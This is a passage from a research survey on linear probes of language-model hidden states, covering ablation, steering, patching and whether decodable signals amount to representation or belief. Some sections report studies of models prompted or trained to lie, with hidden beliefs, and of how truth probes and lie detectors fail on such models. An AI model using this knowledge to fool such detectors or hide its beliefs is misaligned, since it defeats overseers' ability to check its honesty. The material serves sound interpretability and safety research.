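The model's own score here is its probability of stopping, moving on or buying. Failures in the household and shopping tasks leave obvious traces in the text, such as "Nothing happens". A classifier that read only the input matched the probes' perfect score of 1.00, so the probes' scores don't show that the models had computed anything difficult. On the phone tasks, the text classifier scored 0.59 over all the inputs, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the probes, so the models had computed something there that the classifier had not.

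On phones, the models' own scores had a balanced accuracy of 0.59 to 0.63 even with the best threshold, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for the probes. A threshold offset doesn't explain this gap, because it would leave the ranking intact and choosing the best threshold would correct it. Asking the model directly whether the step had worked gave 0.60 to 0.62. This is a fairer test than the model's probability of stopping, which isn't meant to estimate whether the last action succeeded. On phones, then, the signal comes close to the concealed case. In the household tasks, the direct question did much better, at 0.75 to 0.97, so much of the information was available in the output when the model was asked for it.

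Activation patching suggests at which layers the record becomes the main influence on the model's choice. In one 32-layer model, copying the state at layer 24 from a matched phone input reproduced 60% of the screen's effect on the choice but only 25% of the false claim's effect. By layer 30, copying the state reproduced 62% of the claim's effect. These percentages come from pairs in which the model's score changed noticeably, and the screen had little effect on most phone decisions.

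Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also used the probe to block decisions when it indicated that the last step had failed. In simulated shopping with deliberately frequent failures, this raised the success rate from 8.5% to 13.5%, while asking the model the direct question lowered it to 7.0%. In the household tasks, the probe and the direct question each raised success from 42.5% to 61.2%. The probe worked only when trained on states from the same agent. When the researchers trained it on their matched inputs instead, it blocked 95% of purchases, and shopping success fell to 2.5%.

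Labelled examples can also improve the output. The researchers fine-tuned one of the models on phone inputs labelled by whether the action had worked. On apps not in the training data, its own score then detected failures with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the probe on the original model. It still made the same mistakes in the household and shopping tasks.

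## Whether the model uses what the probe decodes

A probe and a model's later layers receive the same hidden state, but they may use different parts of it. Only intervening on the state can show whether the model uses the signal that the probe decodes.

### A signal the model ignores

Suppose a model's state before it responds to a trivia question has two entries. The first is +10 if the names in the question are familiar and −10 if they are rare. The second is +1 if the model has retrieved a candidate answer and −1 if it has not. The model answers when the second entry is positive and declines when it is negative. The first entry has no effect. The model answers half of the questions, and the two entries have the same sign for 90% of those it answers and 90% of those it declines.

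A probe that uses only the first entry of the hidden state predicts, with an AUROC of 0.90, whether the model will answer. Setting that entry to zero would make the probe useless but would not change any of the model's responses. Reversing the second entry, which the probe does not use, would change every response without changing the probe's score.

A trained probe would probably use both entries, but not in the same proportions as the model. The first entry, which the model doesn't use, averages 8 before an answer and −8 before a refusal. The second, which determines the response, averages 1 before an answer and −1 before a refusal. A difference-of-means probe therefore gives the first entry eight times the weight of the second, yet it still has an AUROC of 0.99.

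In a real model, researchers don't know in advance which combinations of entries matter. They can remove a direction from the state, push the state along it, or replace the whole state with one from another run.

### Removing a direction

To remove a direction v of length 1, a researcher subtracts the state's component along it and lets the model continue:

h′ = h − (h·v) v

If every hidden state is given the same component along a direction v, a probe with weights along v gives every example the same score. If the model's behaviour changes, something encoded along v affected it, which may be the property that the probe's labels describe or something correlated with it. If nothing changes, the model does not depend on that direction at that layer and position, though it may have used the information in an earlier layer or have another copy elsewhere.

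Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found in *Amnesic Probing* that a property can be easy to decode but unimportant to the model's task. They studied BERT, which predicts individual words using the text on both sides, and probed its last layer for grammatical properties and named entities. Removing a single direction rarely erases a property, because a new probe can often find it in the remaining directions. They therefore trained a classifier, removed its directions, trained another on the result, and continued until no classifier was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

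BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal, in a setting where it could see the word itself:

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority guess) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
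| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe identified phrase boundaries about 25 points more accurately than always guessing the most common label, but removing that information from the hidden states did not lower the model's word accuracy. For named entities the probe's margin was only 7 points, yet removing them lowered word accuracy by 11 points.

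The last row shows why the random control is necessary. The 87-point loss doesn't prove that BERT relies on grammatical relations, because removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. BERT's states have only 768 entries, so removing any 738 directions removes most of the state.

Elazar and colleagues also report a rank correlation of only 0.085 between probe accuracy and importance to the task. This figure is weak evidence because it comes from six properties, too few for even a correlation of 0.8 to be statistically significant. The result for phrase boundaries also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict. When the researchers hid that word, removing information about the boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

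The kind of error can be more informative than the loss of accuracy. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing part-of-speech information cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, BERT predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200 before the removal. We would expect these errors if BERT had been using part of speech to choose the word.

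Removing directions found by a probe may change a hidden state much more than removing the same number of random directions. In a state with 2,048 entries, a single random direction typically accounts for about 2% of the state's length. A fair control therefore has to remove the same amount of the state as removing the probe's directions does.

### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the removal test to states from before generation. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to respond deceptively with True or False, and took the layer 20 state at the last prompt token. In these states, a direction from earlier research separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing that direction changed the model's answer for 18.1% of the statements, so it affects the output.

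They then divided the direction's effect among the features of a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a state as a sum of feature directions dᵢ with activations fᵢ:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ

probe score ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

They ranked the 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, which is the size of w·dᵢ. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in fᵢ would affect the output margin between True and False. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, although chance alone would give about two. Next they removed sets of 16 features:

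| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Those that best reproduce the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most influential on the margin | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features most aligned with the probe mainly affect the probe's score and not the model's behaviour. Removing these features changed half as many answers as removing those high in both rankings. The aligned features made up 13.9% of the state's length, compared with 5.7% for the others, so the amount removed does not explain the difference. The gap was smaller on statements that the researchers had not used for the rankings, where removing features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers and removing an equal number that were high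 only in alignment changed 8.5%.

However, alignment doesn't measure whether a feature is active, and a feature with zero activation adds nothing to the probe's score even if its direction matches well. The features in the top row, whose selection takes activation into account, shifted the probe's score most and also changed the most answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction did. What this probe detects therefore overlaps considerably with what the model uses. The study is stronger evidence that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter than that the model doesn't use what the probe finds.

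The random features are a weak control. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given prompt, so removing 16 at random usually removes almost nothing.

Removing the truth signal also did not make the model honest. In one run with 800 statements, removing it changed 90 answers, 86 of them from True to False, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

### Pushing the state and the random-direction control

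If steering along v changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way, the later layers respond to v. If it doesn't, the model may not use v, or the steering may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer or position.

A large push to the hidden state can also change answers by disrupting the model. A model reduced to guessing on a yes-or-no question will reverse its earlier answer about half the time, so a 50% flip rate may be due entirely to disruption. Pushing the state equally far in random directions shows how many answers change for this reason.

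Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used this control to test whether models' answers are already determined before they write out their reasoning. They studied two Gemma 2 models (2B and 9B) and three Qwen 2.5 models (1.5B, 3B and 7B) on four yes-or-no tasks:

- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima
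- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible
- whether a conclusion about the order of three objects follows from the premises

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers built a difference-of-means probe on the hidden state at the final colon, using 500 questions, and tested it on another 500. The label was the answer the model went on to give, whether or not it was correct. They randomised which answer was option A, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

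They also replaced the written reasoning in 50 correct replies per model and task, either with dots or with reasoning that implied the wrong answer. The ranges over the five models were:

| Task | AUROC before the reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
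| Sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

The probe was weakest on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers during the reasoning. The test with dots complicates this explanation, because Qwen 2.5 3B kept its answer in all 50 deduction problems without its reasoning. The model could evidently reach those answers without written steps, even though a linear probe at one position could not predict them well (AUROC 0.690).

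The probe predicted the answers on anachronisms almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of them in every model. An answer can therefore be predictable before the reasoning and still change. The near-perfect scores may also be partly due to the questions themselves, since Cox and colleagues report no prompt baseline. A text classifier might well predict what a model will say about whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate.

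### Steering towards the opposite answer

Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered its hidden states along the probe's direction, towards the opposite answer. For comparison, they also pushed the states by the same distance in random directions perpendicular to the probe's, choosing a new direction for each question.

Pushing hidden states along the probe's direction changed more answers than random pushes did for every model and task, usually substantially more. Flip rates from random pushes generally levelled off around 50%, as expected from guessing. In the larger models, random pushes changed fewer answers, which made the difference clearer. The random-push control included questions the model had originally got wrong. The model was probably less certain of those answers, which should raise the control's flip rate and shrink the measured difference.

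Cox and colleagues tried only large pushes. The direction is the difference between the average "yes" state and the average "no" state, so adding it once would move the average "no" state to the average "yes" state. The weakest push was twice that difference and the strongest was 20 times, although replies often became unreadable before that point. The results show that the models respond to exaggerated versions of the difference, but they don't show how much its ordinary variation affects an answer.

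A random direction is also a weak control. Most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions carry little of the variation between real states, and later layers may be insensitive to them. In their tool-call experiments, Esakkiraja and colleagues used a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, which is a stronger control because that direction does carry information.

### Invented premises

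When steering changed a model's answer, the reasoning often changed too. On one question about sport, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then gave the wrong answer that followed from that claim. In other replies, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. For example, one model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

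Cox and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, classify the steered replies. In a sample of 200 that they used to check its consistency, it found:

- 47 with false premises that supported the new answer
- 40 with true premises that did not support it
- 108 with false premises that did not support it either
- 5 with sound reasoning, which must be errors because all the answers were wrong

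When GPT-5-mini classified the same replies again, it chose the same category for 81.5% of them.

The researchers argue that false premises chosen to fit the new answer are evidence of intact reasoning, and so count against the idea that steering merely broke the model. This argument is persuasive for the 47 replies in the first group. But more than half of the sampled replies were incoherent, and incoherence became more common as the steering got stronger, so damage to the model probably explains many of the other changes.

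The main limitation, which Cox and colleagues acknowledge, is that they steered at every token after the prompt, including the answer. The steering may therefore have acted directly on the final choice between yes and no, which could explain correct reasoning followed by a contradictory answer. That direct effect explains the invented premises less well, because they come before the answer, but steering during the reasoning could have produced them without anything being fixed beforehand. Steering only the last prompt position would test whether the early state matters by itself, and stopping the steering before the answer would remove its direct effect on the final choice. Cox and colleagues take no position on whether their intervention changes an early commitment.

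Steering also had little effect on GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for anachronisms, but steering along its direction changed barely more answers than steering in random directions. They suggest that the answers of such models depend more on the written reasoning.

### Replacing a state with one from another run

Patching replaces a whole hidden state with one from another run, instead of editing one direction. If the model then behaves as it did in the other run, the new state was sufficient to produce that behaviour where it was inserted. This does not show which part of the state was responsible, or whether the model would have used that part without the patch. If the patch fails, the state may have lacked the information, or it may have contained the information but not fit the rest of the computation.

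Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used patching to look for solutions to school mathematics problems. They ran each problem with two prompts, one asking for reasoning and one asking for only the final number. They then replaced the last prompt state in the direct-answer run with the state of a single token in the reasoning, at the same layer. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. At least one patch produced the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems, including most of those the model had got wrong with reasoning.

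Requiring at least one successful patch per problem is a generous standard, because about 170 tokens of reasoning and 16 layers allowed roughly 2,700 attempts on each problem. Individual patches succeeded between 18% and 33% of the time, depending on the layer.

As a control, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches and replaced each patched-in state with a random vector of the same length. The answer was still correct in 20.7% of cases. A random vector contains no solution, but it may disrupt the model enough that the model writes out reasoning steps despite the instruction not to. When Llama wrote full reasoning after an ordinary patch, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it wrote only a short final answer.

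Mehrafarin and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the effect to disturbance and the rest to the content of the states. Their control can't support that division, because they tested random vectors only where the real patch had succeeded. Since the real patches succeeded in all of those cases, any change to the state can only lower the success rate, even if the content is irrelevant. A fair comparison would test both real states and random vectors on all the attempts.

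### Directions built with the answer key

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extends this method to 25 tasks and uses the results to alter the state before generation. For every question, the researchers patched each state from the reasoning into the direct-answer run and recorded whether the answer was correct. On average, 17% of the patches succeeded for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. On held-out questions, linear probes predicted which states would succeed with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

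For each question, the researchers averaged the successful states and subtracted half the average of the failed ones. They then rotated the last prompt state of the direct-answer run to point in this direction, without changing its length, and let the model generate normally:

| Last prompt state of the direct-answer run | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46% | 52% |
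| Rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated to the average of the failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated to the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

Writing out the reasoning gave only 69% and 77%, and took at least ten times as many tokens as the rotated state needed.

The researchers used the correct answers to sort the states, so these numbers do not show that the models had solved the questions before answering. If the answer to a question is yes, the successful states are by definition those that make the model answer yes, and their average may simply push it towards that word. Llama's accuracy rose from 58% to 100% on true-or-false questions about logical expressions, where its replies were about three tokens long. Such pushes would tend to cancel when averaged over questions with different answers, which may be why the average direction for a task did not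 help overall.

The mathematics results are harder to explain this way. Llama's accuracy on the school problems rose from 9% to 86%, and its replies averaged 39 tokens, enough for a short calculation. Part of this gain probably comes from a general push to start calculating, since the average direction for the task raised accuracy to 32%.

The study did not test rotation toward a random direction as a control. The average of the failed states is a useful control because it comes from the same reasoning, but the researchers chose those states because they gave wrong answers. A full rotation also keeps only the length of the original state at that layer, so the experiment shows what the model can do from a suitable starting state. When the researchers trained a predictor to estimate the direction from the direct-answer prompt alone, accuracy was the same as without rotation.

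### Success along a direction the model does not use

A successful intervention can be misleading even with a good control. In the trivia example, almost all of the difference-of-means direction lies along the entry for familiar names, which the model does not use. A push of length 10 along this direction, about the length of the state, raises the second entry by 1.24, enough to turn every refusal into an answer. Steering would succeed because of the direction's small component along the second entry, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model relies on how familiar the names are.

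Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more surprising case, in which no part of the direction normally carries the signal. Their example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input x:

hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero. Only the third passes the input to the output. If the input is 4, the state is (4, 0, 4) and the output is 4.

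Now suppose a researcher patches in a run with input 10, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The state becomes (7, 3, 4) and the output becomes 10, as if the patch had replaced the signal. The difference between the runs along that direction comes from the first unit, and the patch transfers it to the second, which is normally inactive, creating a pathway that the network does not use.

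Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. In sentences where John gives something to Mary, the model has to predict "Mary" as the last word. Patching one direction inside a feedforward network reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching all of that network's activations slightly increased it. Part of that direction had no connection to the output. Without that part, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%, as expected if the effect came from the kind of pathway in the three-unit example.

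Patching a direction in the hidden states that layers pass to one another worked better, reversing the preference on average, and most of the effect remained under the same check. Makelov and colleagues argue that such patches are less prone to the illusion, which is reassuring for linear probes because they usually read these states.

### Failure through a crude edit

An intervention can also fail even when the model does use the signal. In the patching study, rotating Llama's state once towards the average of a question's successful states gave 80% accuracy, but rotating every generated state towards the same average gave 6%. A researcher who had tried only the second version might have concluded that the direction was useless.

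Removing more of a signal can also change fewer answers. Tiwari and colleagues identified 126 features that ranked high for both the probe and the output margin. Removing the leading 96 changed 31% of answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10%, because the last features affected the margin in the opposite direction and partly cancelled the change.

Later layers can also restore what a researcher removes. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers and then probed the layers above it. When no input words were masked, those probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so the later layers may have rebuilt the property from information in another form. Makelov and colleagues mention a related problem in which normally inactive components can take over when a researcher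 disables another component.

A model could use a correctness signal to hedge or decline without becoming more accurate. Yuan and colleagues failed to correct mathematical reasoning with a probe's error signal, and Kazei changed few answers by steering along a correctness direction, but neither result rules out this use. A better test for a correctness probe would shift only the hidden state at the last prompt token along the probe's direction, by no more than the usual difference between cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong, and count how often the model declines or expresses doubt. As a control, the test would apply equally large shifts along directions for unrelated properties of the question.

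## When a decodable signal counts as representation or knowledge

The claim that a model knows it is about to fail usually rests on an argument with four steps. For a property P, such as whether the model's answer will be correct, it runs:

1. A probe predicts P from the model's hidden state on new examples.
2. Therefore, the state carries information about P.
3. Therefore, the model represents P.
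4. Therefore, the model knows whether P.

Leakage, small test sets and picking the best of many probes are objections to the starting point, because they cast doubt on whether the probe predicts P at all. If it does, the step to information is almost automatic. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points to a bound on the mutual information:

I(P; state) ≥ H(P) − average loss of the probe

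Here H(P) is the uncertainty about P in bits, and the loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the actual outcome. If a model gets half the questions right, H(P) is 1 bit. If a probe then has an average loss of 0.7 bits on new questions, the state carries at least 0.3 bits of information about correctness, apart from sampling error.

A hidden state can easily carry information about failure without representing it. If a model is worse at film than at geography, a state that encodes only the topic carries information about failure, and about everything else that differs between the two sets of questions. This confound casts doubt on the inference that the state represents failure, though not on the claim that it carries information, because representing that a question is about film is not the same as representing that the answer will be wrong. The objection that the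 model never uses the signal also applies to the inference about representation.

Knowing something takes more than representing it. Harding's account covers representation by parts of a system, and a part can represent something that the whole does not know. For example, the human visual system judges depth partly from small differences between the images in the two eyes, but people can't say how large those differences are. Also, on most philosophical accounts, people know something only if they believe it, it is true, and they are not right merely by luck.

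### Three tests for representation

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a set of hidden states represents a property. The states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and a state must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding describes these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. If a probe does well on new examples, the states meet the information criterion.

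It is harder to test whether the model uses the information, because nobody knows how the later layers decode the state. Harding proposes training several probes as stand-ins for the ways those layers might decode it. The researcher then edits the state so that all of these probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give roughly the same predictions as before. If the model's output gets worse as expected, the model was using the information.

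To show that a model uses some information, an edit that removes it must change the output in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If an edit that removes information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not show this, even if the output got worse, because the model would still be distinguishing singular from plural.

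A model might use a correctness signal to decide which questions to decline. Suppose it declines 60% of the questions it would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right. If it relies on the signal to make these decisions, removing the signal should bring the two rates closer together. A general rise in wrong answers would not be enough to show that the model uses the signal this way.

The third criterion exists because researchers use representations to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, a researcher could edit the state until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original state misrepresented the word's part of speech. A state with no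 information about parts of speech would not misrepresent the word, because it would not represent parts of speech.

When a correctness probe makes a wrong prediction, either the probe misread the state or the state misrepresented the model's chances of answering correctly. The most useful questions for telling these apart are ones the model declines but would answer correctly if it had to. If the probe's score is low on such a question, and raising it by an ordinary amount makes the model answer correctly, the error was in the state. Kazei's steering experiment with Qwen3-1.7B doesn't settle this, because most of the refusals it suppressed turned into wrong answers, so declining had been appropriate in those cases.

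Correctness also differs from Harding's examples because editing the hidden state can change whether the model's answer is correct, while "waltzes" is a noun in that sentence regardless of any edit. If an edit meant to push the model towards failure makes it decline to answer, and the grader counts refusals as failures, the edit itself has made the prediction of failure true. The labels for such a test should therefore come from unedited runs in which the model had to answer.

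No experiment can check that an edit leaves every other property unchanged, so Harding treats the tests as ideals that real experiments approximate. If two properties are so closely correlated that no edit can change one without changing the other, there may be no fact about which of them the state represents. This could be true of a question's difficulty and the model's failure on it, if the model gets nearly all hard questions wrong and nearly all easy ones right.

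### Truth probes that fail on negations

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) make the best-known case against using probes to infer what a model believes. They tested two methods that use hidden states to find out whether a model takes a statement to be true. The model reads a statement such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the probe classifies the hidden state at the end of it. These probes differ from ones that predict the model's own answers, but both kinds involve the same inference from a probe's success to what the model believes.

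Azaria and Mitchell had developed one of the methods, which trains small neural networks on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 60 layers. They tested the probes on subjects that were not in the training data, and then on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges for accuracy cover three late layers:

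| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training that included some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% to 83% | 37% to 41% | 53% to 60% |
| Companies | 72% to 77% | 43% to 56% | 57% to 63% |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would get about 18%, because it would be wrong wherever it was right on the original facts, which is usually about 82% of the time. The actual accuracy was between 18% and 50%, so the probes were apparently still partly following the original statements. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data.

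The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. In the test on facts, negations made up only about 3% of the training statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann accept that adding more would probably produce better probes.

Later work suggests why the probes did worse than chance. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a finding by Bürger and colleagues that models have two directions related to truth. One separates true from false statements in general, while the other reverses when the statement contains a negation. If a probe picks up both, its score is roughly

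score = a·t + b·t·q

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, q is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one, and a and b measure how strongly the probe picks up each direction. On plain statements the score is (a + b)·t, so training on these alone can't separate the two directions. On negated statements it is (a − b)·t, which puts true statements below false ones whenever b is larger than a.

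If this is right, the failures on negations show that a probe can be over 80% accurate on one kind of statement without isolating a representation of truth. The model may still have such a representation.

The second method, by Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It uses pairs of statements, x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe to give them probabilities that add up to 1 and are far apart. Training minimises the average of

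(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%, but only 62.1% with GPT-J, the one model they tested of the left-to-right type described in this report. With LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann got between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible result is 50%, because one can always swap the two labels. In one layer, the probe had learned to detect negation, giving plain statements an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012. A probe that gives 0.99 to every plain statement and 0.01 to every negated one has an almost perfect loss of 0.0001, regardless of which statements are true.

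Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting the average state of each group. After this, a linear probe has the same average score for both groups, so it could hardly produce such a gap. But the figures above come from a network with a hidden layer, which can still separate the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried other settings, and none raised the accuracy above 57%.

Their more general argument doesn't depend on these experiments. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they can establish, and among those, the true statements are nearly the same ones that are widely believed, easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. Logical consistency doesn't single out truth either, because the probability that a statement is both true and widely believed and the probability that it is not both also add up to 1.

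Correctness probes face the same problem, since they may detect topic, fame or difficulty, which correlate with correctness. But researchers can separate these from correctness more easily, by collecting obscure facts that a model gets right and famous ones that it gets wrong, and checking whether the probe's predictions follow correctness or fame.

### From representation to belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers, followed their criticism with four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief. They wrote them for representations of truth, but one can apply them to a signal about the model's own success:

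| Criterion | What it requires | What it would mean for a signal about success |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal is mostly right where one would expect the model to have true beliefs | High for the capital of France, low for the product of two twelve-digit numbers |
| Coherence | It is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations | The same for paraphrases, and never higher for getting two questions right than for getting one of them right |
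| Uniformity | The same way of decoding it works across subjects | One direction for trivia, sums and code |
| Use | The model relies on it as one relies on a belief | The model hedges, declines or calls a tool when the signal is low |

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and none is sufficient alone. Azaria and Mitchell selected their probes for accuracy, and Burns and colleagues selected theirs for a form of coherence. Both methods found signals that resembled a representation of truth but weren't one.

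An accuracy requirement still allows for false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare finding a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to start with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and assume that the speaker is mostly right about those. After that, the interpreter can discover false beliefs about other things.

The evidence that correctness signals meet the uniformity criterion is mixed. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found with trivia questions also worked for questions about birth years, cities and sums, but it was little better than chance on word problems. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the criterion is pragmatic. A model could store the signal in a different place for each subject and still rely on it, but researchers could not decode it for a subject they had not studied. Better decoding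 methods could therefore make an unchanged model meet the criterion, which is strange for a test of what the model believes.

Coherence is easier to test than accuracy because it requires no answer key. If the estimated chance of success is 0.6 for one question, 0.5 for another and 0.7 for getting both right, the estimates are incoherent.

Friedman and Duede object that a signal could meet all four criteria without being a belief. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, whereas belief is supposed to depend on the evidence.

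This suggests testing a correctness signal by putting the same questions in prompts where an error would be harmless and in prompts where it would harm a patient. If the signal drops when the stakes rise but the model can still answer the same share of questions correctly, the signal reflects a policy about when to commit to an answer. Friedman and Duede doubt that ordinary probing datasets can detect such differences, and argue that research on beliefs has to include behaviour across many contexts.

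Testing belief detection directly requires models whose beliefs researchers have established by other means. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that many of the models earlier researchers had trained for this purpose don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. They trained 13 reasoning models with hidden beliefs that appear in the chain of thought and carry over to new tasks, and tested four lie detectors on them. Two were probes, one used output probabilities, and one was a language model that read the chain of thought.

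When models lied because a prompt had led them to, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the probes and the detector based on output probabilities did much worse. The detector that read the chain of thought still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that same text to verify the beliefs. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Their probes detect lies rather than predict correctness, but the results show that a signal can weaken when the belief comes from training instead of a prompt.

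### Less demanding views

Other philosophers are more willing to credit language models with representations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from leading theories of representation: their internal states carry information about the world, affect behaviour, interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from some process of selection.

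Othello-GPT is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its hidden states classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited a hidden state to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. This is better evidence of representation than a change in how often a model refuses, because the new output depends on the specific content of the edit.

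Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs. Belief also involves stable dispositions to act, and they are unsure whether models have these, partly because small changes in a prompt can change behaviour a great deal. Philosophers also disagree about how much internal states matter. *Representationalists* think that a belief is an internal state with a certain content and role, so a probe could help find one. *Interpretationists* think that a system has beliefs if they are part of the best explanation of its behaviour, whatever is inside it. If a model answers "Paul Newman", states 95% confidence and acts accordingly in every other situation, an interpretationist would say it believes the answer, even if a probe's estimate was 20%.

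Under the condition about selection, what a correctness signal represents can depend on how the model was trained. Training to predict text might favour a state that responds to rare names, because such a state helps to predict when a writer will hedge. The state would then have the function of tracking rarity. Llama 3 was trained to refuse questions that it had confidently answered wrong, which could instead favour a state that tracks the model's own failures. Two probes with the same AUROC could therefore detect a representation of failure in one model and of rarity in another.

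One could also avoid the dispute by defining "knows" so that a model knows P whenever a linear probe can predict P from its hidden state. This definition is precise and testable, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to send difficult questions to a larger model. The choice of a linear probe is also not arbitrary, since Harding recommends linear probes as stand-ins for the model's later layers, but adds that evidence about a particular model could overturn the choice.

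However, Ashuach and colleagues found that a probe on one model's states can often predict another model's success, so the definition oddly implies that Llama knows when Gemma is about to make a mistake. The definition also doesn't support the conclusion that a model is hiding what it knows, because hiding something requires knowing it in the ordinary sense, and the definition uses a different sense.

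### Four hard cases

The height of the liquid in a thermometer carries information about temperature, but nothing in the thermometer responds to it. In a thermostat, a similar reading switches the heating on and off. The reading can also be wrong, since a candle next to the sensor will turn off the heating in a cold room. A thermostat therefore arguably meets all three of Harding's criteria, although few people would say that it believes the room is warm. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion helps explain why, because a thermostat has only one signal about one subject and no states for combinations such as "warm here but cold upstairs". Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that robot vacuum cleaners may meet some conditions on representation to a small degree.

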